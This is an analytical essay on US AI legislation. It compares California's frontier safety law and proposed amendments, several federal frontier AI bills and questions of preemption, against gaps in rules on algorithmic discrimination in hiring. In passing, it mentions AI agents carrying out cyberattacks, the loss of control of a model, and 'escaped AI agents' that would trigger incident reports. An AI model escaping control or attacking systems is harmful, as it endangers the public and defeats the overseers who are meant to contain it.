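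Suppose the invented hiring tool rejects a woman in California in 2027, and nobody at the employer reviews the result. She should have received a notice, and she can ask how the software reached its conclusion. If she sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias, which gives employers a reason to test.

None of these rules requires the employer to calculate or publish a selection rate. No California law specifically requires a frontier developer to test its model for bias or to tell the vendor the results. If a recruiter with real authority reviews the score before rejecting the applicant, the privacy agency's rules may not apply. New York City's law has a similar gap. The missing requirements are therefore that the employer publish a ratio, the developer test for bias and an official read both results.

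Each of these gaps could be filled fairly easily with a short amendment to an existing law. It is unclear whether the Legislature wants to do so, as its current plans concern frontier models.

### What California plans to add

On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations for strengthening the state's AI safety laws. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report with help from the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. It is not binding. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists its main proposals:

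- state standards for safety, security and transparency, and independent testing of models
- state power to order an immediate shutdown when a developer refuses to contain a dangerous system
- limits on using AI to design AI, and disclosure of how much computing power developers spend on it
- reports of critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and reports of more kinds of incident
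- whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees

The proposals on independent testing and on contractors would reverse amendments that narrowed SB 53 in 2025. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Nothing in CalMatters' list concerns discrimination, because the four experts kept to Newsom's request for recommendations on AI safety, which he made after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents. They did not lack interest in discrimination. One of them, Alondra Nelson, led work on the Biden administration's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt at length with biased algorithms.

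The group's suggestion that the state might assign auditors to companies, instead of letting companies hire their own, could still help with both goals. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI laboratories so that the work continues. Employers in New York City also choose and pay the auditors of their hiring tools. If California assigned auditors from its new registry, it could do so for both kinds of audit.

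Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Most of the supporters it quotes come from groups that work on frontier AI.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, in Transformer) describes three frontier AI proposals under consideration in Washington in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Two Democrats in Congress have also published outlines that cover more of everyday life.

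| Proposal | Status | Who would test models | What it offers on discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | July bill, now under revision | Licensed private organisations | Nothing known |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Bill of 3 December | Licensed private organisations | Nothing known |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Nothing known |
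| Cantwell's framework | Outline of 7 October | Government and independent experts | Human oversight of decisions on jobs, health care and credit, and a way to challenge them |
| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | Outline of 1 October | Government testing facilities | A general duty to prevent public harm |

Hashim and colleagues mention no duty concerning discrimination in any of the three frontier proposals. Rep. Sara Jacobs also mentions none in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), where she gives public safety, critical infrastructure and national security as reasons for the SAFE AI Act. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A lawyer might try to use this provision against a model that gives women lower scores, but it seems better suited to cases like the break-in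 at Hugging Face. Either way, it would compensate people after a harm but would not warn anyone beforehand.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, copied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, so it leaves out discrimination too. But the bill corrected several weaknesses in SB 53 that matter for early warning:

- Stealing a model's weights would count as a reportable incident even if nobody got hurt, and so would losing control of a model. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in under this rule.
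- Helping people to make a cyber weapon would count toward catastrophic risk, which closes a gap in SB 53.
- A "large" developer would be one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The company with $400 million in yearly revenue, which escapes most of SB 53, would be covered if it had spent that much.

State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports and enforce the rules, according to a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). This part of the bill comes closest to linking the two goals, because they also enforce consumer protection law and often civil rights law. An office that opted in would see both a developer's incident reports and complaints about hiring tools.

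Only the outline from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, clearly joins the two goals. It proposes federal standards and independent audits for models that could cause catastrophic harm, and human oversight of AI in employment, health care and credit. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* also describes a process for people to challenge decisions that AI influenced. The outline would put separate duties in one law, as the EU does, but it is lopsided as a disclosure regime. Developers would have to disclose safety and security risks and report incidents. Rejected applicants could appeal, but under the outline they would get no figures to support their case.

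Pramila Jayapal's outline would require AI companies to get a federal charter and their executives to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The companies would also have a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm. "Public harm" could include discrimination, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company". Without a definition, it would be hard to say whether the vendor of a hiring tool needs a charter.

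### Whether a national law would override state civil rights rules

People who work on discrimination have good reason to ask what a federal frontier law would do to state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that its sponsors published in June 2026. That draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years.

The sponsors replied that civil rights law would survive. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft left in place state rules on how people use AI, as well as generally applicable privacy, consumer protection and civil rights statutes. DLA Piper reads the draft the same way in *US Federal*, adding that it does not apply after a model is deployed. So an employer in New York City would still have had to audit its hiring tool.

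The reply is right about employers but incomplete about developers. Trahan's office named AB 2013, California's training data law, as one that the draft would override. A state law that made developers test models for bias before release would presumably have been overridden too, and Congress offered nothing in its place. Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC* that the draft did not mention discrimination or bias. States could then have required an employer to measure a biased result but could not have asked the developer what caused it.

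People concerned with catastrophic risk also disliked the override. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it overrode so many state laws.

The federal override of state law has since shrunk. The July bill would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it generally left states in charge of how people deploy and use AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published a summary that makes the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Hashim and colleagues found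 that none of the three proposals overrides stronger state laws, and called this a remarkable shift.

A federal minimum for catastrophic risk should leave states free to regulate bias as they like. If its wording left room for a challenge, a court would have to decide whether a duty to publish bias tests is a "more protective" version of a federal duty to publish weapons tests or a different subject. The state law would stand either way, but Congress could avoid the lawsuit by writing that the federal act does not affect any state law on discrimination.

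Industry still wants a single national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends mostly on the group's own assumptions. Its president, Matt Schruers, made a better argument at a panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He argued that if states define AI products differently, companies cannot be sure which rules apply to them, and small firms may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. That concern is reasonable for a hiring vendor with customers in 30 states, but weaker for frontier developers, since the laws in California, New York and Illinois are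 already similar.

Another panellist, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, wanted Congress to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states to keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Under his plan, different governments would pursue the two goals, and a shared reporting channel would have to connect those governments. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them.

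The executive branch can also threaten state rules, even when Congress does nothing. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and to consider withholding funds from states that have them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state replaced with a weaker one five months later.

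### Whether a frontier law crowds out other rules

Another worry is that legislators who have passed a law called a transparency act will consider transparency settled. Events in 2026 give this some support. Illinois passed its frontier law while Colorado dropped its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Zweifel-Keegan described foundation model safety as one of the few kinds of AI legislation to gain momentum.

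But the two trends probably have different causes. Zweifel-Keegan writes that discrimination had become "anathema to Republican regulators", and the bias rules would have been in trouble even without a frontier law. Colorado had no frontier law when it weakened its own Act. California kept legislating after SB 53. According to CalMatters, Newsom signed dozens of AI-related bills in September 2026, including protections for children and workers. Illinois has both a frontier law and a ban on discriminatory AI in employment. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for both frontier safety and civil rights.

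Advocates of frontier safety don't consider the matter settled either. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard because it has no system for verifying what companies report, no minimum standards and no emergency powers. A company that finds a catastrophic risk in its own released model does not have to reduce it. If the law needs more work even on catastrophic risk, its main subject, a legislator can hardly claim that it has dealt with hiring.

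Crowding out is more plausible in staffing and budgets than in lawmaking. A state office with a 48-hour deadline for reports of escaped AI agents will assign its specialists to those reports first. That is a reason to fund the Civil Rights Department separately rather than to delay frontier rules.

### Who loses when one bill must satisfy everyone

SB 53 had a broad coalition behind it, but the coalition did not win over several industry groups. According to the committee, the sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Encode Justice came from the movement against present harms, having started in 2020 as a campaign against using an algorithm in California's bail decisions. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer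 & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the Legislature amended it.

An earlier version of SB 53 passed the state Senate 37–0. Coalition members who cared about more than catastrophic risk got a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The bill gave labour organisations three of the 14 seats on the group that would design the cluster, and gave ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups another three. The plan depended on later funding and has no connection with reporting harms. The drafts in the committee's record never contained a duty to report discrimination, so SB 53 is not evidence that negotiators traded one away.

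AB 2013 is better evidence that negotiators drop the weaker side's demands. According to Ayrapetyan's *Time for California to Act on Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024), the bill first covered the data behind all AI systems, including software that makes decisions about jobs, housing and credit. The final version covered only generative AI, and it passed both chambers, 38–0 and 75–0. That year the Legislature defeated AB 2930, a bill against algorithmic discrimination that Ayrapetyan had testified for. Ayrapetyan thinks decision software is hard to regulate partly because it appears in so many industries. If so, narrowing AB 2013 removed the part that affected the most companies and probably drew the most opposition.

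Broad bills sometimes pass. The EU adopted its AI Act, and in 2026 Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked for a veto. But in Washington the easiest agreement to reach is between large AI developers and safety advocates, and it leaves out civil rights groups. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena's outlet that both sides already support disclosure and outside audits. This is not the alliance that Arnold and Toner hoped for. Safety advocates are now allied with developers, who have more money and lobbyists than civil rights groups and no reason to want a duty to publish bias tests.

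Cantwell's outline is the most likely test of whether a combined bill can survive in Congress, because Cantwell could chair the Commerce Committee once Democrats take control of the Senate in January. The employment provisions would be the obvious ones to cut in exchange for Republican votes and the president's signature. A separate hiring bill would also have little chance of becoming law under this president, but its supporters could keep it intact for a later Congress, and states could continue passing their own laws.
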